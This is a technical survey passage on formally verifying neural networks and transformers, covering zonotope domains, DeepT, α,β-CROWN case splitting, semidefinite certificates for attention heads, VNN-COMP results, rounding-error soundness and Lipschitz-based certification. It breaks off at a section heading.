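In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot gave program analysis a general theory called *abstract interpretation*. The idea is to run a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. An *abstract domain* is the family of shapes used as descriptions, such as intervals. A *transfer function* for an operation takes a shape that contains every possible input and returns a shape that contains every possible output. Many papers call this function an "abstract transformer", a term unrelated to the transformer architecture.

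Ordinary programs have loops, and much of the theory is about finding a shape that stays valid however often a loop runs. Most neural networks have no loops, but they are much more nonlinear. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, explain that this difference forced researchers to design new domains and rules. The verifier AI2 applied the approach to image classifiers in 2018, using zonotopes. DeepZ followed that year with tighter zonotope rules for common activation functions, and DeepPoly used linear bounds in 2019.

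### What each shape keeps

A box stores one interval per quantity, and even linear operations can enlarge it. Rotating a square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond is √2 times as wide as the square. Eight rotations return the square to its starting position, but if each rotation is applied to the previous box, the final box is 16 times as wide as the square. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) calls this accumulated error the wrapping effect and adapts two remedies from numerical analysis to neural networks. One is affine arithmetic, the calculation method behind zonotopes.

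A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, called symbols, that each lie between −1 and 1. Each quantity's bounds are its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Linear operations act directly on the coefficients and lose no precision, so eight rotations return the original square. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) point out in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that computing the bounds takes time proportional to the number of quantities times the number of symbols.

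A ReLU needs an approximation. The zonotope rule encloses its graph between two parallel lines and uses a new symbol for the position between them. For an input z in [−2, 2], the lines z/2 and z/2 + 1 give

ReLU(z) = z/2 + 1/2 + e/2, with e a new symbol.

In the small network from the first section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the two copies of x₂ cancel, and the result is

y = x₁ + 1 + (e₃ + e₄)/2,

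which lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound is as good as the one from back-substitution. The lower bound is worse than the 0 that intervals give, because the strip's lower edge has to be parallel to its upper edge. Horizontal lines at 0 and 2 would restore the lower bound but raise the upper bound to 4. Albarghouthi observes that richer domains allow more rules of which none is always better than the others, and that it is hard to predict which will work well in practice.

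A polyhedron can be any region described by linear inequalities, but the number of inequalities can grow exponentially. DeepPoly limits this number by storing only two numbers and two linear functions per neuron, as *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* describes. The two linear functions don't have to be parallel.

| Shape | Stored for each quantity | Range of y (true range [0, 2]) | Computation |
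|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Two numbers | [0, 4] | About the same as running the network twice |
| Zonotope | A centre and one coefficient per symbol | [−1, 3] | One forward pass over all coefficients |
| DeepPoly's polyhedra | Two numbers and two linear functions | [0, 3] | A backward pass for each layer |
| General polyhedra | Any number of inequalities | [0, 2] at best | Can grow exponentially |

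Zonotopes suit attention because they are propagated forwards through the network, which avoids the large coefficient matrices of back-substitution. Unlike forward linear bounds, they represent each quantity with a single expression, so uncertain terms shared by two quantities can cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

### A product whose factors share a symbol

Let x = 1 + e and y = 1 − e, with e between −1 and 1. Both x and y range over [0, 2], so a box analysis bounds xy by [0, 4]. But xy is actually 1 − e², which lies in [0, 1].

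The plane bounds from the section on products do somewhat better. Here the two upper planes are 2x and 2y, and each can reach 4. Their average, x + y, always equals 2, and every other weighted average has a higher maximum. The best plane therefore gives [0, 2].

A zonotope verifier multiplies the two expressions:

xy = 1 + (e − e) − e².

The linear terms cancel. If the rule treats e² as a product of two unrelated numbers between −1 and 1, the result is [0, 2] again. If it uses the fact that e² lies in [0, 1], the result is the exact range, [0, 1]. The verifier stores this range as 1/2 + e′/2, where e′ is a new symbol. It doesn't record that e′ depends on e, so later operations can't use the fact that xy equals 1 only when e is 0.

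### DeepT: matching the shape to the input

DeepT, the verifier that Bonaert and colleagues presented in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, applies these ideas to every operation in a transformer. Its domain, the *multi-norm zonotope*, has two groups of symbols:

x = c + Aφ + Bε.

Each entry of ε lies between −1 and 1, as in an ordinary zonotope. The vector φ as a whole has a norm of at most 1, so it can describe a perturbation of a word's embedding within a Euclidean ball. Approximation errors from later operations go into ε.

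Suppose a 256-dimensional embedding may move by up to r in Euclidean distance, and a neuron adds up its entries. The multi-norm zonotope gives the exact maximum change in the sum, √256 · r = 16r. An ordinary zonotope has to enclose the ball of possible embeddings in a box, which allows a change of 256r. If r instead limits the sum of the absolute changes, the true maximum is r, but the box still allows 256r. DeepT can use the exact norm at every step, while CROWN uses it only when back-substitution reaches the input.

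### Fast and precise dot products

To multiply a query by a key, DeepT splits each into a centre and a deviation, as in the section on products. The zonotope represents the linear terms exactly. DeepT computes a range for the product of the two deviations, a · b, and adds a new symbol to represent that range.

The fast version applies norm limits to one deviation and then to the other. Suppose again that the deviations a and b each have 64 entries and a length of at most 1. Every entry of a is at most 1 in size, so a · b is at most |b₁| + … + |b₆₄|, which is at most √64 = 8 for a vector of length at most 1. The fast bound is therefore 8 times too large, compared with 64 times for bounding the products one by one.

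The precise version bounds each product of two symbols separately, using [0, 1] for a square eᵢ² and [−1, 1] for a product of different symbols. This gives the exact answer in the example with 1 + e and 1 − e. The work grows with the square of the number of symbols, so a thousand symbols require about half a million pairs per dot product. The code release, eth-sri's *DeepT*, specifies a graphics card with 11 GB of memory for the experiments that use only the fast version and Shi and colleagues' CROWN-BaF, and one with 24 GB for the full set.

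### Handling the softmax as a whole

DeepT's form of the softmax, which contains only score differences, avoids a product of two varying quantities. boundlab, a software library with the same rule, lists the only operations it needs: subtraction, exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal. The form works especially well with zonotopes because subtraction is exact. Take the scores

s₁ = e₁ + 0.1e₂ and s₂ = e₁ − 0.1e₂.

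Each score lies between −1.1 and 1.1. With intervals alone, their difference could be as large as 2.2, and the first weight could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90. With the zonotope, the difference is at most 0.2 because e₁ cancels, so the weight lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

The rule for the exponential must then give the reciprocal a positive denominator. When the difference ranges from −2 to 2, the smallest-area strip between two parallel lines allows the exponential to be as low as −2.89. Winninger and colleagues prevent this by requiring the lower line to touch the curve no more than one unit to the right of the range's left end. The resulting strip stays at or above zero but is almost twice as tall, 5.92 instead of 3.03.

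This extra height can be worthwhile. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* reports that building the softmax from exponentials and a reciprocal can fail completely when scores vary widely, because the denominator's range crosses zero. Its method starts from log-sum-exp instead. Wei and colleagues' results also support bounding the softmax as a single function.

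DeepT also requires the attention weights to sum to one. In a zonotope, this requirement is an equation between symbols. Let

w₁ = 0.5 + 0.2e₁ + 0.1e₂ and w₂ = 0.5 − 0.2e₁ + 0.1e₃,

where e₂ and e₃ stand for approximation errors. The weights sum to one only if e₂ + e₃ = 0. If both tokens have the value 10, the output is 10 + e₂ + e₃. Without the equation its range is [8, 12], and with it the output is exactly 10. Such equations can also narrow the range of a symbol. For example, 0.3e₁ + 0.1e₂ = 0 forces e₁ to lie between −1/3 and 1/3.

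### Merging symbols

Almost every nonlinear operation adds a symbol. In Shi and colleagues' models, a 32-token sentence has 4,096 scores per layer. With DeepT's form of the softmax, the denominator of each weight contains 31 exponentials of score differences, or about 127,000 per layer. The products, reciprocals and ReLUs bring the number of new symbols to about 160,000. Storing the layer's 8,192 outputs would take 1.3 billion coefficients, and the next layer would add more.

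DeepT keeps the number down by retaining the symbols with the largest coefficients and merging the others into one new symbol per quantity. This is sound but loses some dependence. Take

x = e₁ + 0.1e₂ + 0.1e₃ and y = e₁ + 0.1e₂ − 0.1e₃.

The difference between x and y is 0.2e₃. If the verifier merges e₂ and e₃, it stores x = e₁ + 0.2e₄ and y = e₁ + 0.2e₅. The large shared term e₁ still cancels, but the bound on the difference doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

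Merging error symbols can cause only a small loss of precision. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions* tested merging on classifiers with two inputs and layers of 200 neurons, where each layer adds about 200 symbols. Limiting the error symbols to 128 reduced the certified part of the input plane by at most 1.3 percentage points, because the merged symbols had tiny coefficients. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) keeps new errors in a separate box attached to the zonotope, with one number per quantity, and turns them into shared symbols only when a linear operation mixes them.

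### How much DeepT gained

Bonaert and colleagues reported that DeepT's average certified radii were 28 times as large as those of the previous state of the art, CROWN-BaF, which combines forward and backward linear bounds. They perturbed word embeddings within norm balls and tested transformers trained on SST and Yelp that used normalization without the division step. Zhang, Shen and colleagues confirm that DeepT is more precise than CROWN-BaF but slower.

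The ratio of 28 partly reflects the baseline's loose bounds. CROWN-BaF's radii shrink quickly with depth, and when a radius is very small, even a small absolute increase gives a large ratio. Liu and colleagues also enlarged these radii considerably by using better product planes, without changing the domain.

In tests on Shi, Jin and colleagues' vision transformers, DeepT verified few of the images that plain CROWN had failed to verify. The tests excluded images that CROWN could verify, so they don't show which method is better overall.

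### Spending precision where it decides the proof

A more precise domain slows down every operation, including those that a coarser domain already handled precisely enough. So program analysts often begin with a coarse analysis and refine it only where a proof fails.

Targeted refinement worked well on the classifiers with two inputs. With small square perturbation sets, a verifier based on Taylor polynomials left 24.7% of the input plane uncertified. Better polynomials at every neuron reduced this to 23.6%. Keeping the Taylor polynomials but halving each perturbation set along the most useful direction reduced it to 22.1%, but required twice the computation. The better polynomials helped more at larger perturbations, where they alone reduced the uncertified share from 46.5% to 39.6%.

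### Polynomial and hybrid zonotopes

A *polynomial zonotope* can store products of symbols, so it represents 1 − e² exactly. The fast-growing polynomials that Zhang, Huang and colleagues used for attention in GPT-2 are of this kind.

The growth depends heavily on the number of input symbols. There are 15 different terms of degree four or less with two symbols, but about 186 million with 256 symbols, one for each dimension of a perturbed word. The largest image test in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions* therefore used two symbols, one for brightness and one for contrast. On a six-layer MNIST classifier without attention, the method certified every allowed change of contrast for 58 of 60 digits, while intervals certified no digits for any change.

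Its softmax rule was also tested separately, on three scores that vary independently around 1.5, 0 and −1. The largest score provably stays largest up to a radius of 0.750. Intervals certified a radius of 0.456, two linear versions of the rule certified 0.576 and 0.614, and a version of degree four certified 0.622. Raising the degree of the approximation further didn't help, because the domain stored only polynomial terms up to degree three.

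*Hybrid zonotopes* add symbols that can only be −1 or 1, together with linear equations between symbols. They can represent a ReLU exactly, because a two-valued symbol can select the active piece. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) applies them to image networks, and *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) to recurrent ones. But computing exact bounds on a single quantity requires solving a mixed-integer program, which can take exponential time.

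Winninger and colleagues add a dot product rule and faster bounds to hybrid zonotopes, aiming to make them usable for language models. To find a lower bound on a quantity, they subtract a multiple of each equation from it and then ignore the equations. Any multiple gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can search for the one that gives the tightest. For the output 10 + e₂ + e₃ with e₂ + e₃ = 0, subtracting nothing gives a lower bound of 8, and subtracting the equation once gives the exact value, 10.

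They have not tested the method on a transformer, and they warn that the faster bounds may be too loose. Their main dot product rule also contains an error. To bound the product of two deviations, it uses only the product of their lower limits and the product of their upper limits. If equations confine one deviation to [0, 1] and the other to [−1, 0], both of these products are 0, so the rule treats the product of the deviations as always 0, although it can be as low as −1.

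### Limits that better rules can't remove

For any continuous function, one can build a ReLU network that approximates it and whose interval bounds come as close as desired to the true range. But Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved in 2021 that for every network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that intervals can't prove. The two theorems are compatible because the specification in the second can depend on the network.

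According to the doctoral thesis *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), methods for training networks to be both accurate and easy to certify are ineffective in all but the simplest settings.

Triangles around individual ReLUs have limits of their own. Consider the larger of two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, written as

max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x).

The triangle's upper edge gives ReLU(y − x) ≤ (y − x + 1)/2, so the bound on the maximum is (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network that computes the maximum has exact bounds on every box when each neuron has a separate convex relaxation, so rewriting the network can't fix this in general.

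Bounding neurons jointly solves this example but not all others. Let x lie between −1 and 1, with h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). The smaller of the two is always 0. The possible pairs (h₁, h₂) form an L, and the smallest convex region around it is a triangle that contains (1/2, 1/2). A verifier that stores this triangle before the next layer must therefore allow the smaller value to be 1/2. Yuhao Mao, Yani Zhang and Martin Vechev proved that relaxations of any fixed number of neurons and layers remain inexact in general. Adding specially designed neurons or splitting the input set can make them exact.

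These theorems concern ReLU networks, so they apply to a transformer's feed-forward layers but not directly to attention. Ataei's theorem gives a similar limit on separate linear bounds for the products in attention.

### Rounding, and errors in the rules themselves

A proof that holds for real numbers can fail when the network runs with rounded numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases on real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.000003. The order of additions also affects the result, so the same network can give different outputs on different hardware. They note that such differences are large enough to invalidate many existing proofs.

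A careful implementation rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. A zonotope verifier can instead add the largest possible rounding error to a symbol. The bounds are valid for the network's actual computation only if they account for the order in which the hardware adds numbers, or for every possible order. Rounding matters most when the certified radius is tiny. On Shi and colleagues' three-layer models, the radius certified with intervals was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so adding such a small change to an embedding entry near 1 would leave the stored value the same.

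The alternative is to verify the program code directly, which is still much harder. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 problems with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

Mistakes in the transfer functions are a separate risk, as the published formulas for GaLileo's softmax bounds and Winninger and colleagues' dot product show. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) addresses this risk with ProveSound, which automatically checks whether a verifier's rules are sound. ProveSound has proved the soundness of rules that combine intervals with zonotope expressions.

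## Optimised slopes, case splitting and conic programs: tighter bounds at a higher cost

When a proof fails, a verifier can try again with the same set representation but more computation. It can adjust the free slopes of its linear bounds, divide the problem into cases, or bound many products together in one larger optimisation problem.

### Adjusting slopes by gradient descent

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below a ReLU, and CROWN chooses 0 or 1 by comparing areas. The best slope, however, depends on what later layers do with the output. Let z lie between −2 and 2, and let

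g = ReLU(z) − z/2,

which equals |z|/2 and is therefore never negative. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line gives g ≥ (α − 1/2)z, which has a minimum of −2|α − 1/2|. Both of CROWN's choices give a lower bound of −1. A slope of 1/2 gives 0, which is exact.

α-CROWN searches for such slopes by gradient steps. It computes the certified bound, works out how the bound would change with each slope, and moves every slope in the direction that raises it. All settings along the way are sound, so the search can stop at any time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that α-CROWN optimises the bounds on hidden quantities together with the final bound. This matters because those hidden bounds determine the ranges for later relaxations.

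Products of two varying quantities allow the same kind of adjustment. Shi, Jin and colleagues added interpolated planes to α-CROWN in 2024. Huang and colleagues optimised these planes in 2026, as did Liu and colleagues.

Adjusting slopes tightens the bounds on attention only modestly. In Ataei's tests on single heads of GPT-2 small, α-CROWN's median gap was 13% to 22% smaller than CROWN's, but α-CROWN took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds per case, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for CROWN. Much of the remaining gap comes from bounding each operation separately, which no choice of slopes avoids.

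### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound divides the problem into cases, bounds each one, and divides again where the bound is too loose. In the small network from the first section, y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), with a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 2.5. Back-substitution gives an upper bound of 3, so the first attempt fails. Splitting on the sign of a, and then on the sign of b where necessary, completes the proof:

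| Case | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | b/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | proved |
| a ≥ 0 | a + b/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | split again |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | a + b = 2x₁ ≤ 2 | proved |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | a = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | proved |

Each case also restricts the inputs, and plain bound propagation ignores this restriction. When a and b are both positive, y = 2x₁. The minimum of 2x₁ over all inputs is −2, although x₁ can't be negative in this case because a + b = 2x₁. β-CROWN uses the restriction by subtracting a non-negative multiple β of each quantity that the case assumes to be positive. This can only lower the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound:

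y ≥ 2x₁ − β(a + b) = (2 − 2β)x₁.

With β = 1, the bound rises from −2 to 0, the exact value. The verifier can search for good values of β using gradient steps, as it does for slopes.

A single split at zero makes a ReLU exact, but splitting only reduces a product's error. For x and y in [−1, 1], the unavoidable error at the centre of the box is 1. Splitting the range of x in half reduces this to 1/2 in each case, and splitting both ranges reduces it to 1/4. Cutting each range into m equal parts creates m² cases and divides the error by m². Reducing the error of one product to 1% of its original size therefore takes 100 cases, and doing the same for two unrelated products takes 10,000.

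With hundreds of thousands of products, the choice of splits matters. GenBaB splits the range of an intermediate value rather than handling one operation at a time, because several operations often use the same value. In a sentence of 32 tokens, each entry of a query appears in 32 products, one per key, so a single split tightens the bounds on all of them. Splitting the range of a score also narrows the range of every exponential in which that score appears.

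GenBaB looks up each splitting point in a table computed in advance. For each possible range, the table contains the point that minimizes the total gap between the upper and lower bounds on the two sides of the split. This point is the midpoint for a product, but it lies nearer the upper end for an exponential, where the curve bends more. Computing the table took 746 seconds for the vision transformers, but each model needs only one table.

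The other choice is which quantity to split. Computing full bounds for every candidate would take too long, so during its first attempt at a proof, GenBaB saves a linear bound on each hidden quantity directly in terms of the input. To assess a candidate split, it recalculates only the relaxations that use the split quantity and relies on the saved bounds for everything earlier.

On the narrowest GELU network, a simpler selection rule with splits at the midpoint verified 64 of 100 images. GenBaB's selection rule raised this to 74, and optimised splitting points raised it to 82. On the widest network, the simpler rule verified 39 images, and neither refinement increased that number.

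On the four vision transformers discussed earlier, where GenBaB had up to 300 seconds per image, splitting the ReLUs alone produced nearly all the gain. This is probably because one split removes the error from a ReLU but only halves the error from a product.

Shi, Jin and colleagues also tested the single-layer attention networks that Wei and colleagues had used for their softmax bounds. Each pixel of an MNIST image could change by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the number of images verified out of 500.

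| Network | Wei and colleagues | Optimised slopes | With splitting | Not broken by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Big | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

On the two smaller networks, case splitting let the verifier prove safe nearly every image that the attack could not get misclassified. On the largest network, 250 such images remained unproven.

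### One semidefinite program for a whole head

The third approach, called *lifting*, treats every product as a new variable and requires the new variables to be consistent with one another. Take the earlier example of f = x² + y² + (x + y)² on the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, where bounding the three squares separately gave 4 and the true maximum was 3. Multiplied out, f is 2x² + 2xy + 2y². Write P for x², Q for xy and R for y². Then

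f = 2P + 2Q + 2R, with P + R ≤ 1.

Both expressions are now linear, but nothing yet limits Q. For real x and y, the matrix [P Q; Q R] is positive semidefinite, which means that multiplying it on both sides by any vector (v₁, v₂) never gives a negative number. Here the result is (v₁x + v₂y)². Therefore Q² ≤ PR, so Q is at most 1/2 and f is at most 2 + 1 = 3, the exact maximum. Maximising a linear function under such a condition is a *semidefinite program*, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

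Ataei applies this idea to an attention head. One matrix contains the movements of all the tokens, the attention weights, and every product of two of these quantities. The scores depend on products of query and key movements, and the output depends on products of weights and token movements, so both are linear functions of the matrix entries. The matrix therefore preserves the link between the attention weights and the token values, which score intervals lose. Ataei solved the program for a case in which raising a key's score lowers its value, and obtained the exact worst case.

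To encode the softmax, the program must also link each attention weight to its logarithm tⱼ, which is the weight's score minus the log-sum-exp of all the scores. The weight equals exp(tⱼ), but this equality isn't convex, so the program relaxes it. It requires the weight to be at least exp(tⱼ), a convex condition known as an exponential cone constraint, and to lie below a chord of the exponential. It also requires the weights to sum to one.

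The looseness that remains has three sources:

- The chord lies above the exponential by an amount that grows roughly with the square of the range of tⱼ. For a range of 0.1, the largest error is 0.13% of the smallest possible weight. For a range of 1, it is 21%.
- The matrix entry for a query movement times a key movement can differ from the actual product. Both movements are at most proportional to the radius, so the difference is at most proportional to its square.
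- The matrix entry for a weight times its own token's movement can also be wrong. The ranges of both factors shrink with the radius, so this error shrinks with its square too.

Ataei proved that the total gap is therefore at most a constant times the square of the radius. The constant depends on the size of the token vectors and the head's matrices, but not directly on the number of tokens or dimensions. The output's range shrinks only in proportion to the radius, so the bound becomes nearly exact for small perturbations. An excess weight matters only if the key's value is higher than the average that the head outputs. This helps on trained heads, where most of the chord error comes from keys with small weights and low values.

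### Results on GPT-2 small

Ataei compared the methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, at the fifth token of each of five texts. After normalization, each token vector could move by a given percentage of its length. The table gives the median gap as a percentage of the output's range.

| Query | Radius (%) | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.39 |
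| Fixed | 0.5 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Fixed | 1 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Fixed | 2 | 25.5 | 19.9 | 4.8 |
| Varying | 0.1 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Varying | 0.2 | 18.6 | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| Varying | 0.5 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 4.8 |
| Varying | 1 | 217 | 172 | 9.8 |

The conic certificate was tighter in all 5,760 cases. CROWN's gap was typically 4.4 to 4.7 times as large as the conic certificate's with a fixed query and 7.8 to 22 times as large with a varying one. But CROWN took at most about 0.02 seconds per case, while the conic certificate's semidefinite program took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one. The conic certificate's gap also shrank no faster than CROWN's as the radius decreased.

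With a varying query, even the conic certificate was often loose at larger radii. At a radius of 1%, across three positions in the texts, the gap between the bound and the output at the worst input found was at most 1% of the output's range in only 7% of cases. At a radius of 0.1%, tested only at the fifth token, the gap was that small in 54% of cases. The true shares may be higher, because the search may have missed the worst input.

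The main difficulty is how far the attention weights can move. On artificial heads, every method Ataei tested gave loose bounds when several keys were competing and the logarithm of a weight could vary by between 1 and 8 (a factor of between 2.7 and about 3,000). On heads where one key clearly dominated, even a simple bound became nearly exact at the largest ranges. Among the cases from trained GPT-2 heads, 94% fell in the difficult range at a radius of 1%, and only two of 6,480 across all radii had a key that provably dominated.

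Splitting can help here too. For one text, Ataei split the score intervals of the 144 heads and solved up to 24 semidefinite programs per head. At a radius of 1%, this reduced the median gap from 8.7% to 2.0%.

Running time rises quickly as texts get longer. With a varying query, one head took a median of 22 seconds at the fifth token, 115 at the ninth and 382 at the thirteenth. At 382 seconds per head, running all 144 heads one after another would take about 15 hours. Ataei also describes a smaller program whose size grows only linearly with the number of tokens, but hasn't measured how much precision it loses.

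A solver's answer is only approximately optimal, so it isn't automatically a certificate. In a preliminary run, the solver reported a maximum that was too low in 230 of 60,154 cases, by up to 0.00066. Ataei's correction uses duality, by which any suitable set of multipliers for the constraints, optimal or not, gives a valid upper bound. The program adjusts the solver's multipliers to meet the sign conditions, then adds enough to the bound to cover any remaining violation and the rounding errors. On GPT-2, the correction typically raised the bound by only 0.0000002. It also let the solver stop earlier, which made the solver five times faster.

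### Complete transformers in the verification competition

The conic certificate covers one head, not a complete network. The main public comparison of verifiers for complete networks is VNN-COMP, an annual competition. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that the organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost and teams choose their settings before the final test problems become public.

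The transformer benchmark dates from 2023 and was still part of the competition in 2026. It consists of two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. One has two layers and cuts each image into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and cuts it into 16. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The verifier has 100 seconds to prove that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range.

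The α,β-CROWN team, whose verifier combines all the linear methods above, designed the benchmark and deliberately kept the models shallow and narrow. The team also replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which divides by a number fixed after training and is therefore linear during verification.

α,β-CROWN won the competition in 2023, 2024 and 2026. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, counting both proofs and counterexamples. Of the 209 it left unsolved, 91 came from four other benchmarks, so it must have solved at least 82 of the 200 transformer problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems in the main track. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

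Ladner and colleagues also report on a deliberately simple entry that used CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the simple entry ran without a graphics processor.

A benchmark with image generators includes larger networks, from 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some with vision transformers. Each network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimates that distance from the image. The specification requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance. The two leading tools each solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. Only five input numbers vary, compared with 3,072 for the image classifiers, so a verifier can split the input ranges directly. The number of parameters alone is therefore a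 poor guide to how hard a proof is.

The competition's sentence-classification benchmark, safeNLP, leaves the language model out of the proof. The language model first converts each sentence into a vector, and the tools then verify a ReLU classifier that has about 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input. Each proof covers every vector in a given box.

A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times as large as either classifier in the transformer benchmark. Architecture matters as well as size. α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems on two convolutional networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, which are much larger than the transformer classifiers.

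The transformer benchmark is also a weak test of soundness. Its designers removed most images on which an attack succeeded, so a faulty verifier that declared everything proved would rarely be caught by a counterexample. Across the main track, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN.

### Whether exact verification is possible in principle

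With unlimited time, splitting can settle almost every question about a transformer that reads a fixed number of tokens from a bounded set. If the smallest margin is positive, the bounds become tight enough to prove it once the cases are small enough. If it is negative, a fine enough search finds a counterexample. The procedure can run forever only if the smallest margin is exactly zero.

Deciding that remaining case requires exact reasoning about exponentials of real numbers. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that an algorithm can decide statements about such exponentials if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. Replacing the softmax with sparsemax, which has no exponentials, avoids the issue and lets mixed-integer programming solve the problem exactly. A computer's finite precision also avoids it because the number of possible inputs is finite, although there are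 far too many to check one by one.

If sentences can be any length, verification may be impossible even with unlimited time. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether a given transformer encoder accepts any input. Verification includes this problem, because one property to verify is that an encoder never accepts. They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for all encoders of the idealised kind that theorists use to study what transformers can compute. With fixed-width arithmetic the question becomes decidable, but in some settings it is NEXPTIME-hard, so the time needed can grow at least exponentially with the size of the problem.

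## Architectures and training methods that make transformers easier to verify

Developers can also change the model so that a simple bound is tight enough. They can leave the division out of layer normalization, limit how fast the output can change with the input, replace the softmax with a function that a solver can represent exactly, or train the model on its own certified bounds.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

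A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. A classifier with a known L needs no separate verifier. If the winning class leads by a margin M and distances are Euclidean, no input change shorter than M/(√2 · L) can alter the label. With L = 1 and a margin of 2, this certified radius is 1.41. Computing it takes only one run of the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

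The product of the layers' constants is a valid L for the whole chain. A matrix's constant is its largest singular value, and a ReLU's is 1. For an ordinary trained network, this product is usually too large to be useful, so designers constrain every matrix during training, typically to give each layer a constant of at most 1. They also train for large margins, because even with a small L, the radii are tiny if the margins are.

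Dot-product attention doesn't fit this scheme. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that it has no finite constant over all inputs. For a small case, let three tokens be the single numbers x, t and −t. Let each score be the product of two tokens, and let the values be the tokens themselves. The output at the first token is

f(x) = (x exp(x²) + t exp(xt) − t exp(−xt)) / (exp(x²) + exp(xt) + exp(−xt)).

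At x = 0, the three weights are equal and the output is 0. The slope there is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. A tiny change in x shifts attention from one distant token to the other, and the output changes more the further apart they are. Likewise, the general proof shows that when one token is zero, the slope grows with the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

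Attention has a Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs, because bounded tokens have bounded variance. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the known bounds on this constant grow with both the sequence length and the magnitude of the inputs. Layer normalization keeps attention's inputs bounded, but it can magnify a small change about 316 times. GPT-2 small has 24 normalizations inside its blocks, so even if every other operation had a constant of 1, multiplying the constants would give an L of about 10⁶⁰. L also has to hold where the model is steepest, whereas bound propagation only has to cover one perturbation set.

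### Scores based on distance

Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between the query and the key. In the example, the scores at x = 0 become 0, −t² and −t², so distant tokens receive almost no weight. The slope at that point never exceeds 1.65 for any t. Distance-based attention is guaranteed to have a finite Lipschitz constant only if the query and key matrices are identical. With two arbitrary matrices, it has no finite constant, just like dot-product attention.

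The bound no longer depends on the size of the inputs, but it still depends on their number. For Euclidean distances, it grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length. For a single layer with one head of width 64, an input of 1,000 tokens, and matrices that all have norm 1, the formula gives a bound of about 74.

The change did little harm to accuracy in small models that predict text one character at a time. With a fixed learning rate, the best test loss was 1.017 with dot products (eight layers) and 1.008 with distances (twelve layers). Dividing each attention layer by the bound on its Lipschitz constant, which makes that constant at most 1, raised the loss from 1.168 to 1.246 at two layers, but the best result was 1.029, at sixteen layers. The experiments constrained only the attention layers and aimed to make them invertible, not to certify robustness.

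### Language models with an enforced bound

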